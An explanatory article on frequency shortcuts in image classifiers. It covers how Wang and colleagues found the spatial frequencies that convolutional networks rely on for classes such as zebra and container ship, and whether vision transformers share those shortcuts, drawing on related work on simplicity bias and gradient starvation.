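# Do frequency shortcuts learned by a convolutional network transfer to a vision transformer trained on the same classes?

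## Frequencies, shortcuts and the two kinds of network

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "container ship". Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn from large sets of labelled photographs, but they often learn something narrower than what a person would call recognising a zebra. One example is a frequency shortcut, a small set of spatial frequencies (coarse or fine wave patterns in the picture) that is enough for a network to assign images to a class, whatever else the images show. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues at the University of Twente looked for such sets in convolutional networks, the older of the two main designs for image classifiers. They then gave a vision transformer, the newer design, pictures that held only those frequencies. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), they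 reported that the transformer still recognised most images of some classes.

The result helps an engineer decide whether to replace a convolutional network that relies on a bad cue with a transformer. The swap can help if the network relies on the cue because of its architecture. But if the cue comes from the training photographs and any capable network will learn it, the swap achieves little, and the photographs or the training have to change. The result also matters to anyone who treats agreement between two different networks as a check, since networks with a common weakness will often be wrong together.

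Evidence of shared weaknesses also comes from research on image backgrounds. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds from other photographs and used 20 classifiers to find the hardest way of pairing eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background. Li then tested that pairing on held-out classifiers and new photographs. The full pool of 40 classifiers included convolutional networks, transformers and other designs. For the 14 held-out classifiers whose accuracy barely changed from pasting alone, mean accuracy fell from 50.3% on random pairings to 43.7% on the hard one. Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea accounted for most of the drop. Because this result is an average over a mixed group, it doesn't show how far the weaknesses of convolutional networks in particular carry over to transformers.

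### An image as a sum of waves

A digital picture is a grid of brightness values, with one grid for each colour channel. The two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites such a grid as a sum of waves. Each wave runs across the picture in its own direction and, as course notes from Queen's University explain, has its own frequency, amplitude and phase. For a square image *N* pixels wide, with brightness *f* at column *n<sub>x</sub>* and row *n<sub>y</sub>*, *Multi-scale structural complexity as a quantitative measure of visual complexity* (2024) gives the usual formula:

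$$F(k_x,k_y)=\sum_{n_x=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n_y=0}^{N-1} f(n_x,n_y)\,e^{-2\pi i\,(k_x n_x+k_y n_y)/N}$$

Each pair (*k<sub>x</sub>*, *k<sub>y</sub>*) stands for one frequency component, a wave that completes *k<sub>x</sub>* cycles across the width of the picture and *k<sub>y</sub>* across its height. Together, the two numbers determine the wave's direction and fineness. *F* is a complex number whose magnitude is the wave's amplitude, or strength, and whose angle is its phase, which determines where the crests lie. At (0, 0) there is no wave, and *F* is the sum of the image's pixel values, as a University of Toronto lecture explains, so it sets the overall brightness.

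A 224 × 224 pixel image, a common input size, has 50,176 frequency components. They come in mirrored pairs of equal amplitude, so there are about half as many distinct waves. The coarsest wave completes one cycle across the image, and the finest along either axis completes 112, or one cycle for every two pixels. "Low" frequencies have few cycles per image and "high" frequencies have many, but there is no agreed cutoff between them. In photographs, most of the amplitude is at low frequencies.

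To delete a frequency, a researcher sets its value to zero and runs the transform backwards. Each wave spans the entire picture, so this can change pixels everywhere, whereas covering part of the image changes only that part. No choice of frequencies will separate a zebra from the grass, because every remaining wave carries brightness from both. Deleting all the high frequencies leaves a blur of broad light and dark patches, while deleting the low ones leaves thin lines and grain on a nearly even grey. The result is harder to describe when only a scattered 5% of the frequencies, about 2,500 components, is kept. In the examples that Wang and colleagues print, the filtered pictures hold traces of texture, shape or colour that a person would not rely on alone to name the object.

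### Why low frequencies are not simply shape

People often equate low frequencies with shape and high frequencies with texture. *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data* (2020) makes roughly this distinction, describing shapes as low-frequency because they belong to extended objects and textures as high-frequency because they are small-scale patterns. There is some truth in this, since a blurred photograph of a ship still shows its rough form.

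Shape and texture can each span low and high frequencies. The outline of a ship is an edge, and a sharp edge contains frequencies from across the spectrum. *GPU-Friendly Laplacian Texture Blending* (2025), a computer graphics paper, makes this point about abrupt transitions in general, and its test textures range from low-frequency to high-frequency noise. A pattern's frequency also depends on its distance from the camera. Frequency is measured in cycles per image, not per animal, so a zebra's stripes have a lower frequency when it is close to the camera than when it is far away. The boundary between shape and texture depends on how detailed the model of the shape is. *Graph entropies in texture segmentation of images* (2015) observes that an object's small bumps count as texture under a coarse model of its shape, but some of them count as shape under a finer one.

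Hybrid images show that low and high frequencies can each carry the shape of a face. *Harmonic Analysis of Social Cognition* (2021) describes one that Aude Oliva of MIT made for *New Scientist* in 2007, with Marilyn Monroe in the low frequencies and Albert Einstein in the high ones.

Measurements show that networks with more shape bias tend to have more low-frequency bias, but with clear exceptions. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 versions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, that differed only in training. They measured shape bias on pictures with the shape of one class and the texture of another, as the share of correct answers that followed the shape. They measured low-frequency bias as accuracy on blurred images divided by accuracy on clean ones. The two measures correlated at 0.66, with outliers in both directions.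 A network with SIN training, which uses stylised images whose original textures an algorithm has replaced, had a shape bias of 0.81 and a low-frequency bias of 0.56. The ordinary baseline had a higher low-frequency bias, 0.63, but a shape bias of only 0.21.

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) added noise to images in one frequency band at a time, each an octave wide (a doubling of frequency), and measured how much noise in each band it took to spoil recognition. Across 76 networks, three properties of the resulting sensitivity curve explained 51% of the variance in shape bias.

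Low frequencies do not always come from the object. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) attributes the lowest frequencies in tissue slides, textiles and other texture-driven images to background features such as shading and camera effects. A list of the frequencies a network uses is therefore not enough to identify what it has learned. That requires looking at the filtered images, since Wang and colleagues found some frequency shortcuts closer to texture and others closer to shape.

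### How the two networks process a picture

A convolutional network (CNN) slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, over the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the products, which produces a map of where a certain small pattern occurs. Later layers apply further filters to these maps. Each value therefore depends on a window of pixels, called its receptive field. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) describes how this window grows from layer to layer while staying centred on one location. The design assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together (locality). Because it uses the same filter across the whole image, it also assumes that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere. The most relevant CNNs here are ResNet18, ResNet50 and VGG16, whose numbers refer to their layers.

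A vision transformer (ViT) starts by cutting the image into square patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the ViT, turns each patch into a list of numbers and feeds the lists to a transformer, a design from language processing, as if they were the words of a sentence. A 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives 196 patches. The central operation, attention, updates each patch with a weighted mix of all the patches, using weights computed from what the patches contain. Opposite corners of the image can thus affect each other in the first layer. The pixels inside a patch still enter together, so a ViT keeps some locality, but far less than a CNN. ViT-B, the base size, has about 86 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. The same paper warns that transformers generalise poorly when training data are scarce because they lack the CNN's assumptions, which is relevant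 when a training set has only ten classes.

There is reason to expect the two designs to use frequencies differently. *Beyond Compression* (2026) cites an earlier argument that attention acts as a low-pass filter, weakening high frequencies increasingly with depth. This filtering probably doesn't apply directly to the input, so a ViT may still be able to use the fine frequencies on which a CNN relies. Attention averages across patches, and detail finer than a patch is already in the patch's list of numbers before any averaging starts. In the noise experiments of Subramanian and colleagues, ViT-B was sensitive to a band 2.30 octaves wide, the narrowest of all 76 networks. The band was 1.00 octave wide for people and 5.98 for the widest network, a ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to its input.

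### Shortcuts and simplicity bias

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. In the best-known example, from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs, by tracing its decisions back to the pixels behind them. For many horse pictures, the decision depended on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag. Cutting out the tag sharply weakened the "horse" response, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The pictures came from Flickr, where horse photographs very often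 had a copyright mark, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) neither the organisers nor the competitors noticed for years.

Retellings tend to leave out that this classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique, rather than a neural network. Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested a neural network that they had fine-tuned on the same photographs. Its decisions rested on the horse and rider, and removing the tag made almost no difference. It had a different shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the image border. So a cue can be present in the data and help predict the class without every model learning to use it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the neural network had already been trained on other images.

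Architecture alone can sometimes block a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars always appeared top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. They note that a convolutional network could not have used this shortcut, because its shared filters make location hard to use. They list four things that determine which solutions are easy for a network to learn: the architecture, the training data, the loss function (the score that training is meant to reduce) and the optimisation method.

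Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to use the simplest feature that predicts the label. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour alone is enough except for polar bears, so a network may never learn the animals' shapes. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between two classes. On their artificial data sets, networks relied only on the simplest feature, in some cases even where the complex ones predicted the label better. Features in photographs are not sorted by simplicity in this way, so networks trained on them may be less likely to rely on a single feature.

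Whether a CNN and a ViT learn the same shortcut depends largely on what makes a cue the simplest. Both networks should learn a cue that is simple because of how the classes differ in the photographs. But if the cue is simple only for a network with sliding filters, as location is simple only for one without them, the transformer may well learn a different cue.

### Hits and false alarms

A classifier's true positive rate (TPR) for a class is the share of that class's images that it labels correctly. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of images from all other classes that it wrongly assigns to that class. The rates published by Wang and colleagues imply a test set of ten classes with 50 images each. If a network labels 40 of the 50 zebras and 45 of the 450 other images in such a set as "zebra", its TPR for zebra is 40/50 = 0.80 and its FPR is 45/450 = 0.10. Despite the low FPR, more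 than half of the images it labels "zebra" (45 of 85) are not zebras.

The true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are not very informative on their own. A network that answers "zebra" to every image has a TPR and an FPR of 1 for that class, and one that guesses evenly among the ten classes scores about 0.10 on both. Wang and colleagues keep only one class's most important frequencies in every test image, and take a high TPR together with a high FPR as a sign of a shortcut. The high TPR means that the few remaining frequencies are enough for the network to recognise the class, while the high FPR means that the same frequencies also lead it towards that class when they come from pictures of ships or frogs.

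### Three senses of transfer

The claim that a shortcut "transfers" from a source network (here, the CNN in which researchers found the frequencies) to a receiving network can mean three things, some much stronger than others. The weakest is that the receiving network can classify images from the source's frequencies alone. This doesn't show that it relies on those frequencies when the rest of the image is available, just as people's ability to read a sentence with its vowels removed doesn't show that they normally skip the vowels.

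A stronger claim is that the receiving network relies on those frequencies even when it sees the whole image. To test this, one can corrupt only those frequencies and see whether accuracy falls. Shah and colleagues ran a similar test on their artificial features. In one data set, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, and either half was enough to determine the label. Shuffling the digits among the images reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles barely changed it.

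The strongest claim is that both networks compute the same internal feature, meaning that some part of the transformer responds to the same pattern as some part of the CNN. Matching predictions cannot establish this, because two networks can use the same frequencies in different ways. Establishing it would require comparing their internal activity.

Published tests of frequency shortcuts across architectures mainly address the modest claim that the receiving network can classify images using the source network's frequencies. Wang and colleagues filtered the images and recorded how the transformer classified them. A high false positive rate (FPR) adds a little information because it means the transformer also assigns filtered images of other classes to the class being tested, but the rate is still measured on images with 95% of their frequencies removed.

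## How class differences in the training images become frequency shortcuts

A network can use a set of frequencies as a shortcut for recognizing zebras only if zebra photographs differ from photographs of the other classes at those frequencies. But photographs from different classes differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference a network has learned to use. Wang and colleagues therefore started with artificial images, where they could choose the differences.

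### The artificial images

They divided the spectrum of a 32 × 32 pixel image evenly into four bands, from B1 (the lowest frequencies) to B4 (the highest), and built one data set around each band. Each data set has four classes, labelled in the table by what distinguishes them. The table shows the B1 and B4 sets, and the B2 and B3 sets follow the same plan.

| Class | Bands in the B1 set | Bands in the B4 set | Fixed pattern |
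|---|---|---|---|
| Single-band | B1 | B4 | no |
| Marked | B2, B3, B4 | B1, B2, B3 | yes |
| Three-band | B2, B3, B4 | B1, B2, B3 | no |
| All-band | all four | all four | no |

The fixed pattern consists of eight frequencies, with 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 15 cycles in both directions. Every image of the marked class contains it, and Wang and colleagues removed those frequencies from the other classes. To make an image, they drew at least eight frequencies at random from the bands of its class. The probability of a draw depended on the distance $r=\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$ from the centre of the spectrum, where *u* and *v* are the cycles across and down the image:

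$$\Pr(r)=S\cdot\frac{1}{r+1},\qquad S=\frac{1}{\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{1}{r+1}}$$

Here *R* is the largest distance, and *S* makes the probabilities add up to 1. A distance of 1 is eight times as likely as a distance of 15 (1/2 against 1/16) if the class's bands include both. The rule favours low frequencies, as photographs do.

### Which class the networks learned first

A network that always learned coarse patterns first would learn the single-band class early in the B1 set and late in the B4 set. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet18 on each set and followed its F1-score for every class over the first 500 updates of its weights. The F1-score combines the true positive rate (TPR) with precision, the share of a network's "zebra" answers, say, that are right:

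$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{TPR}}{\text{precision}+\text{TPR}}$$

The network in the earlier example found 40 of the 50 zebras but labelled 85 images "zebra", so its precision is 0.47 and its F1-score is 0.59.

On all four sets, including the B4 set, the single-band class generally had the highest score in the first updates, followed by the marked class. Three other convolutional networks, AlexNet, ResNet9 and VGG16, also learned the single-band class first. The networks learned a class earlier when its frequencies set it apart more clearly, whether or not those frequencies were low.

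Single-band images in the B4 set lack all the coarse patterns that the other three classes have, so a network could recognise them by that absence without having learned to detect the highest band. There is some evidence of this in the next test, in which Wang and colleagues removed two of the four bands from the test images and recorded how the networks' answers changed.

For ResNet18, accuracy on the all-band class fell by one percentage point on the B1 set and rose by one on the B4 set. The supplement by Wang and colleagues gives figures for the other three networks, and the table shows the range of changes across those three in percentage points.

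| Data set | Bands kept | Marked | Three-band | All-band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | B1, B4 | −7.6 to −1.2 | −0.8 to −0.4 | −2.0 to −0.2 |
| B2 | B2, B4 | −6.6 to −1.2 | −0.6 to +2.2 | −10.8 to −7.0 |
| B3 | B3, B4 | −14.0 to −1.8 | −12.8 to +1.8 | −26.4 to −21.0 |
| B4 | B1, B4 | −5.4 to −0.2 | −37.4 to −25.2 | −3.8 to −0.2 |

The table omits the single-band class because its accuracy never changed. This result is not very informative, since the filter always kept the only band in that class's images. Most of the other changes are small, so half the spectrum was usually enough for classification. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of frequency shortcuts.

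On the B3 set, the networks misclassified many filtered all-band images as the single-band class. They did the same with 9 to 20% of the three-band images, even though those images had only B4 frequencies left after filtering and the single-band class has only B3. The most likely explanation is that the networks had partly learned to recognise the single-band class by its lack of low frequencies.

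On the B4 set, all three networks failed on the three-band class, but in different ways. ResNet9 mistook the filtered images for the marked class, while VGG16 mostly mistook them for the all-band class. So even convolutional networks learned slightly different rules from the same training images.

### Two meanings of "low frequencies first"

Wang and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on regression, where a network learns to output a number rather than a class. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves, with 5 to 50 cycles over the range of the input. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest-frequency one. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning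 methods* (2025) describes this order as well-supported, but *Is the Frequency Principle always valid?* (2025) reports exceptions that depend on the network's initial weights.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because "frequency" means something different in the two cases. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) distinguishes the frequency of an image from the frequency of the function a network computes, which is how rapidly its output changes with its input. Suppose a network adds up the fine grain in an image, and its score for "single-band" rises smoothly with the total. The network uses high image frequencies, but the function it computes has a low frequency. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that image classifiers, too, learn low-frequency functions first. A network that does so can still learn the B4 class early.

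Networks trained on ordinary photographs tend to learn low image frequencies first, as *EfficientTrain++* (2024) found by training and testing on blurred images. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that networks trained on small photographs were most sensitive to low frequencies. They could not tell whether this was because photographs contain more low-frequency content or because of the networks' convolutional design. The results on the artificial images favour the first explanation, because the order in which networks learned frequencies changed with the data.

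Architecture still affects which frequencies a network can use. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) made pairs of classes that differed in a single wave, which predicted the label perfectly but was hidden in much stronger noise. They tested waves from across the spectrum. For many of these waves, convolutional networks fitted the 10,000 training images almost without error but failed on new images, and the difficult waves varied from network to network. Removing the pooling layers, which shrink a network's internal maps by merging neighbouring values, largely evened out the results. A difference between classes may therefore have to be large, such as a whole missing frequency band, before we can expect different networks to all find it.

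### Comparing the spectra of real classes

To look for such differences in photographs, Wang and colleagues devised a measure called ADCS, the accumulative difference of class-wise average spectrum. It compares one class with every other class at one frequency (*u*, *v*):

$$\mathrm{ADCS}^{c_i}(u,v)=\sum_{c_j\neq c_i}\operatorname{sign}\bigl(E_{c_i}(u,v)-E_{c_j}(u,v)\bigr)$$

$E_{c}(u,v)$ is the average amplitude of that frequency over all images of class *c*. The sign function turns each difference into +1, 0 or −1, so a class gains a point for every class with a lower average and loses one for every class with a higher average.

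Suppose that at some frequency the average amplitude is 40 for zebras, 25 for container ships and 10 for humming birds. Zebra exceeds both other classes and scores 1 + 1 = 2. Container ship scores −1 + 1 = 0, and humming bird scores −1 − 1 = −2. With ten classes, scores can range from −9 to 9.

The measure does not account for the size of the differences. If the zebra average were 26 instead of 40, all three scores would stay the same. It also does not account for variation among images within a class, so a high score does not mean that the frequency separates individual zebras from individual ships.

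On ImageNet-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, zebra has more energy than the other classes at middle and high frequencies, as its stripes would suggest. Siamese cat has more at low frequencies. Container ship stands out at the frequencies that correspond to horizontal and vertical lines. Wang and colleagues describe humming bird inconsistently. In the main text, they say it has much less energy than other classes across almost the whole spectrum, but in the appendix they mention its high energy at many high frequencies.

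They then trained ResNet18 on these photographs and, during the first 1,200 updates, tested it on images with only the lower or only the upper half of the bands. Zebra generally had the highest precision and humming bird the highest true positive rate, so they concluded that the network learned these two classes fastest. Neither measure is enough alone. For example, a network can get high precision on zebra by rarely answering "zebra". But ResNet50 and VGG16 generally scored higher on both measures for these two classes than for the others, which makes the conclusion more plausible.

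A network can learn a class early without learning a shortcut for it. When Wang and colleagues later tested ResNet18 on small sets of frequencies, they found shortcuts for zebra and container ship but not for humming bird. They also warn against using ADCS to predict which class a network will learn first. ADCS is best used to find candidate shortcuts.

### Why one cue crowds out the others

An early cue does harm mainly when the network doesn't go on to learn the rest of the animal. Shah and colleagues proved that this happens in one simple setting. Each example in their data is a list of *d* numbers. The first number is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. The second is 0 for one class and either 1 or −1 for the other, so separating them takes two thresholds. Either number alone determines the label, and the rest are noise.

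The theorem concerns a network with one layer of *k* hidden units, trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. If *d* is large enough and the training set is of a suitable size, then with high probability the network soon classifies new examples almost perfectly, and the weights from the first two numbers to hidden unit *j* satisfy

$$|w_{1j}|\approx\frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}\left(1-\frac{c}{\sqrt{\log d}}\right),\qquad |w_{2j}|=O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\right)$$

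where *c* is a constant. The weight on the simple number is larger by a factor of roughly √*d*, and the weight on the other barely moves from its random starting value. The network ends up ignoring a perfectly good feature.

Shah and colleagues also measured how much accuracy networks lose by relying on a simple feature that predicts the label less well than complex ones. Their networks reached about 95% accuracy on new examples when the data had one simple feature that allowed 95% accuracy and several complex ones that each allowed 100%. They reached 100% when the simple feature was absent. Şirin and colleagues report a similar result for real images such as textiles, where networks relied on a few low frequencies although higher ones predicted the label better.

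One explanation is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, each training image raises the score of its correct class in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives that class. For a zebra photograph, this factor is 0.4 when *p* = 0.6, but only 0.01 once the network has learned the stripes and *p* has risen to 0.99. That leaves hardly any error from which to learn the legs and head.

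*Gradient Starvation* (2020) makes this precise. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if making *i* stronger in the data lowers the trained network's response to *j*:

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_j^{*}}{\mathrm{d}(s_i^{2})}<0$$

Here $s_i$ is the strength of feature *i*, and $z_j^{*}$ is the response to feature *j* at the end of training. The paper proves that the stronger of two features reduces the network's response to the weaker one when some training examples contain both. The proof assumes two classes and a very wide network that behaves almost linearly.

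The number of training images also affects which features a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, counting the bits needed to describe the rule and to correct its errors. If a complex rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than a simple one but saves half a bit of corrections per image, it gives a shorter total description only beyond 20,000 images. Networks trained on coloured handwritten digits switched features broadly as this account predicts. If the simple cue makes no errors, however, the complex rule saves no corrections, and more images of the same kind will not favour it.

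The training images determine which cues are available, but the training method helps determine how many of them a network learns, so one cue need not crowd out the others. *Gradient Starvation* proposes a penalty on large output scores, which weakens the coupling between features. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, used Shah and colleagues' images of a digit above a vehicle and changed the training procedure so that networks also picked up information about the vehicle.

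### The missing transformer

Wang and colleagues ran the artificial tests on convolutional networks only (AlexNet, ResNets and VGG16). The tests show that class differences in the data influence what these networks learn, but they do not show whether a vision transformer would learn the same classes first. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) notes that simplicity bias also exists in transformers.

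A transformer may learn the classes in a different order from a convolutional network. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) compared image networks from CLIP, an OpenAI system trained to match pictures with captions. They divided each network's sensitivity to low image frequencies by its sensitivity to high ones. After further training on a classification task, the ratio was 3.18 for a base-size transformer, 1.59 for a ResNet-50 and 0.57 for a ResNet-101. The two ResNets differ so much from each other that attention alone can't explain the transformer's higher ratio. Still, a transformer that is relatively more sensitive to low frequencies might be slower to learn a class that differs from the others only in the highest band. Training one on the B4 set would test this directly.

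## How a convolutional network's frequency shortcuts are found

Comparing average spectra shows which frequencies a network could use to recognise a class, but not which ones it actually uses. To find those, Wang and colleagues deleted frequencies from photographs and measured the effect on a trained network's answers. They examined six convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-10: ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16, and three more ResNet18s trained on altered images.

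### Ranking frequencies by deleting them

For one network and one class, say zebra, the procedure has six steps:

1. Take the zebra images and delete one frequency from all of them, in every colour channel.
2. Run the network on the altered images and record how much its loss rises.
3. Put the frequency back, delete the next one, and continue until every frequency has a score.
4. Rank the frequencies by score and keep the top 5%. This gives the dominant frequency map (DFM) for zebra, a mask with ones at the frequencies to keep and zeros everywhere else.
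5. Apply the mask to every test image of every class, so that ships and frogs also keep only the frequencies in the zebra map.
6. Run the network on these DFM-filtered images and calculate its TPR and FPR for zebra.

Each network has ten maps, one per class, and therefore ten filtered versions of the test set. The score in steps 2 and 3 is the average rise in loss over the images $X_c$ of class *c*:

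$$s_c(u,v)=\frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x\in X_c}\Bigl[\ell\bigl(x_{-(u,v)},c\bigr)-\ell(x,c)\Bigr]$$

Here $x_{-(u,v)}$ is image *x* without frequency (*u*, *v*), and $\ell$ is the loss. With cross-entropy, the loss for one image is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If deleting the frequency lowers *p* from 0.95 to 0.94, the loss rises from 0.051 to 0.062, which adds 0.011 to the sum. The network still classifies the image as "zebra", so measuring accuracy alone would miss the change.

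This sensitivity matters because a photograph hardly changes when it loses one wave out of tens of thousands. Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021) had measured accuracy in a similar deletion test in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They deleted whole bands of frequencies because a single frequency may have no significant effect and testing every frequency of a large image may take too long. Recording the loss makes small effects easier to detect, but testing every frequency still takes a lot of computation. With 50 zebra photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, one class's map takes about 2.5 million classifications, or half that if the researchers delete mirrored frequencies in pairs. Wang and colleagues chose ImageNet-10 partly because it needs less computation than the full ImageNet. For larger datasets, a method published in 2025 samples whole groups of frequencies.

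### Why false alarms count as evidence

A high true positive rate on filtered images may not indicate a shortcut, since the remaining frequencies might still show a recognisable zebra. Wang and colleagues therefore identify a shortcut only where the false positive rate is also high, meaning that the network also classifies filtered images of ships and frogs as zebras.

They set no threshold for "high", although their supplement mentions that thresholds could be used to automate the search. Requiring a TPR of at least 0.5 and an FPR of at least 0.1 happens to reproduce every shortcut they name at the 5% cut-off and adds no others. However, the network with SIN training (on stylised images with replaced textures) narrowly misses the TPR threshold for airliner (TPR 0.46, FPR 0.13) and the FPR threshold for golden retriever (TPR 0.60, FPR 0.08).

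A criterion that requires a high false positive rate (FPR) can miss a shortcut so reliable that it causes no false alarms. If a source tag appears in horse photographs and nowhere else, a mask that preserves only the tag will give a high true positive rate and an FPR near zero on photographs from the same collection. This is the kind of shortcut that made the horse classifier famous.

Second, a high FPR may come from a default label and have little to do with the mask. Filtered photographs look nothing like the training images, and a network that must choose one of ten labels may default to one of them. If it labels most filtered images "container ship", both the FPR and the TPR for that class will be high under almost any mask. A control for this would keep a random 5% of the frequencies, or another class's 5%, and count how often the network still predicts "container ship". Wang and colleagues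 report no such control. A default label can't fully explain results where the TPR is far above the FPR, because the network still separates the class from the others. It could explain more of the result where the two rates are closer.

### Needed one at a time, tested together

The ranking and the filtered test can easily give different results for the same set of frequencies. The ranking measures whether the network needs a frequency when it has all the others, while the filtered test measures whether the top-ranked frequencies are enough on their own.

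The method can overlook redundant frequencies. Suppose a zebra's stripes put energy into 40 neighbouring frequencies, and any 20 of them are enough for the network to recognise the zebra. Deleting one hardly changes the loss, because 39 remain. All 40 then get low scores and may be missing from the map, even though together they would make an excellent shortcut.

A high TPR in the filtered test shows that the retained frequencies are sufficient, regardless of how the researchers chose them, but a low TPR is much weaker evidence that the network has no shortcut. On wagon images, all six networks had a TPR of 0 after filtering, compared with 0.76 to 0.86 before. The networks may recognise wagons from a broad range of frequencies, or the ranking may have missed the set that matters.

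An earlier algorithm by the same group, introduced in the 2022 workshop paper *Frequency Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, handles redundancy better. According to *DFM-X* (Wang, Brune and colleagues, 2023), it also goes through the frequencies one by one, but leaves a frequency deleted if the deletion does little harm. In the example, it would delete the first 20 stripe frequencies, after which the remaining 20 would begin to matter and it would keep them. The order of deletion therefore decides which 20 are kept, and Wang and colleagues gave this as a reason for replacing the algorithm. Restoring each frequency before deleting the next makes the order irrelevant, but it doesn't measure how frequencies work in combination.

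The earlier algorithm also used test images to choose the frequencies. Whether the 2023 method did the same is unclear from its description. If it did, the researchers chose and tested each map on the same images, and the TPRs are probably somewhat too high.

The ranking may also favour strong waves, since deleting one distorts the picture more. Abello and colleagues saw this effect when they compared two ways of scoring frequency bands. On ImageNet photographs of animals, accuracy fell most when they deleted low frequencies. When they divided the fall in accuracy by the distortion (the mean squared change in the pixels), middle and high frequencies scored higher. Wang and colleagues do not correct for distortion. In their maps of the top 1% of frequencies, the networks mostly share the same dominant frequencies, which correspond to horizontal and vertical lines. Those waves tend to be strong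 in photographs of buildings, vehicles and horizons, so their high rank may partly reflect their strength.

### Three convolutional networks

The table gives the TPR and then the FPR of three networks from Wang and colleagues, each tested on images filtered with its own top-5% maps.

| Class | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 0.08 / 0.00 | 0.54 / 0.22 | 0.18 / 0.01 |
| Wagon | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
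| Humming bird | 0.40 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Siamese cat | 0.80 / 0.04 | 0.42 / 0.04 | 0.66 / 0.04 |
| Ox | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.22 / 0.15 |
| Golden retriever | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.20 / 0.05 | 0.12 / 0.03 |
| Tailed frog | 0.14 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.00 |
| Zebra | 0.80 / 0.12 | 0.16 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Container ship | 0.54 / 0.19 | 0.70 / 0.23 | 0.70 / 0.42 |
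| Trailer truck | 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.10 / 0.02 | 0.22 / 0.06 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ResNet18 has frequency shortcuts for zebra and container ship, ResNet50 for airliner and container ship, and VGG16 for container ship. On unfiltered images, the networks have average true positive rates of 0.92, 0.86 and 0.91, respectively, and no false positive rate above 0.05.

ResNet18 correctly labels 40 of the 50 filtered zebra images, but it also labels about 53 of the 450 other images "zebra". It correctly labels 40 of the 50 filtered Siamese cat images too, with only 16 false positives. The cat frequencies are just as sufficient as the zebra frequencies, and Wang and colleagues leave the cat off ResNet18's list only because its false positive rate is low. Whether the cat frequencies count as a shortcut is mostly a matter of definition. VGG16 correctly labels 35 of the 50 filtered container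 ship images, but it also labels 189 other images "container ship", so a general bias toward that label may account for part of its score.

Unfiltered pictures also give evidence of a shortcut for zebra. Wang and colleagues showed a network a photograph of a person in zebra-patterned clothes, and it classified the picture as zebra with 99.84% confidence. It gave a photograph of a horse 2.11% for zebra and 93.73% for ox. When they blended the two pictures, its confidence in zebra was 97.26% with 40% clothes and 60% horse, and 21.23% with 20% clothes. The network seems to rely on stripes and make little use of the animal's body. However, this is only one pair of pictures, and ImageNet-10 has no label for a person or a horse, so neither picture had a correct label.

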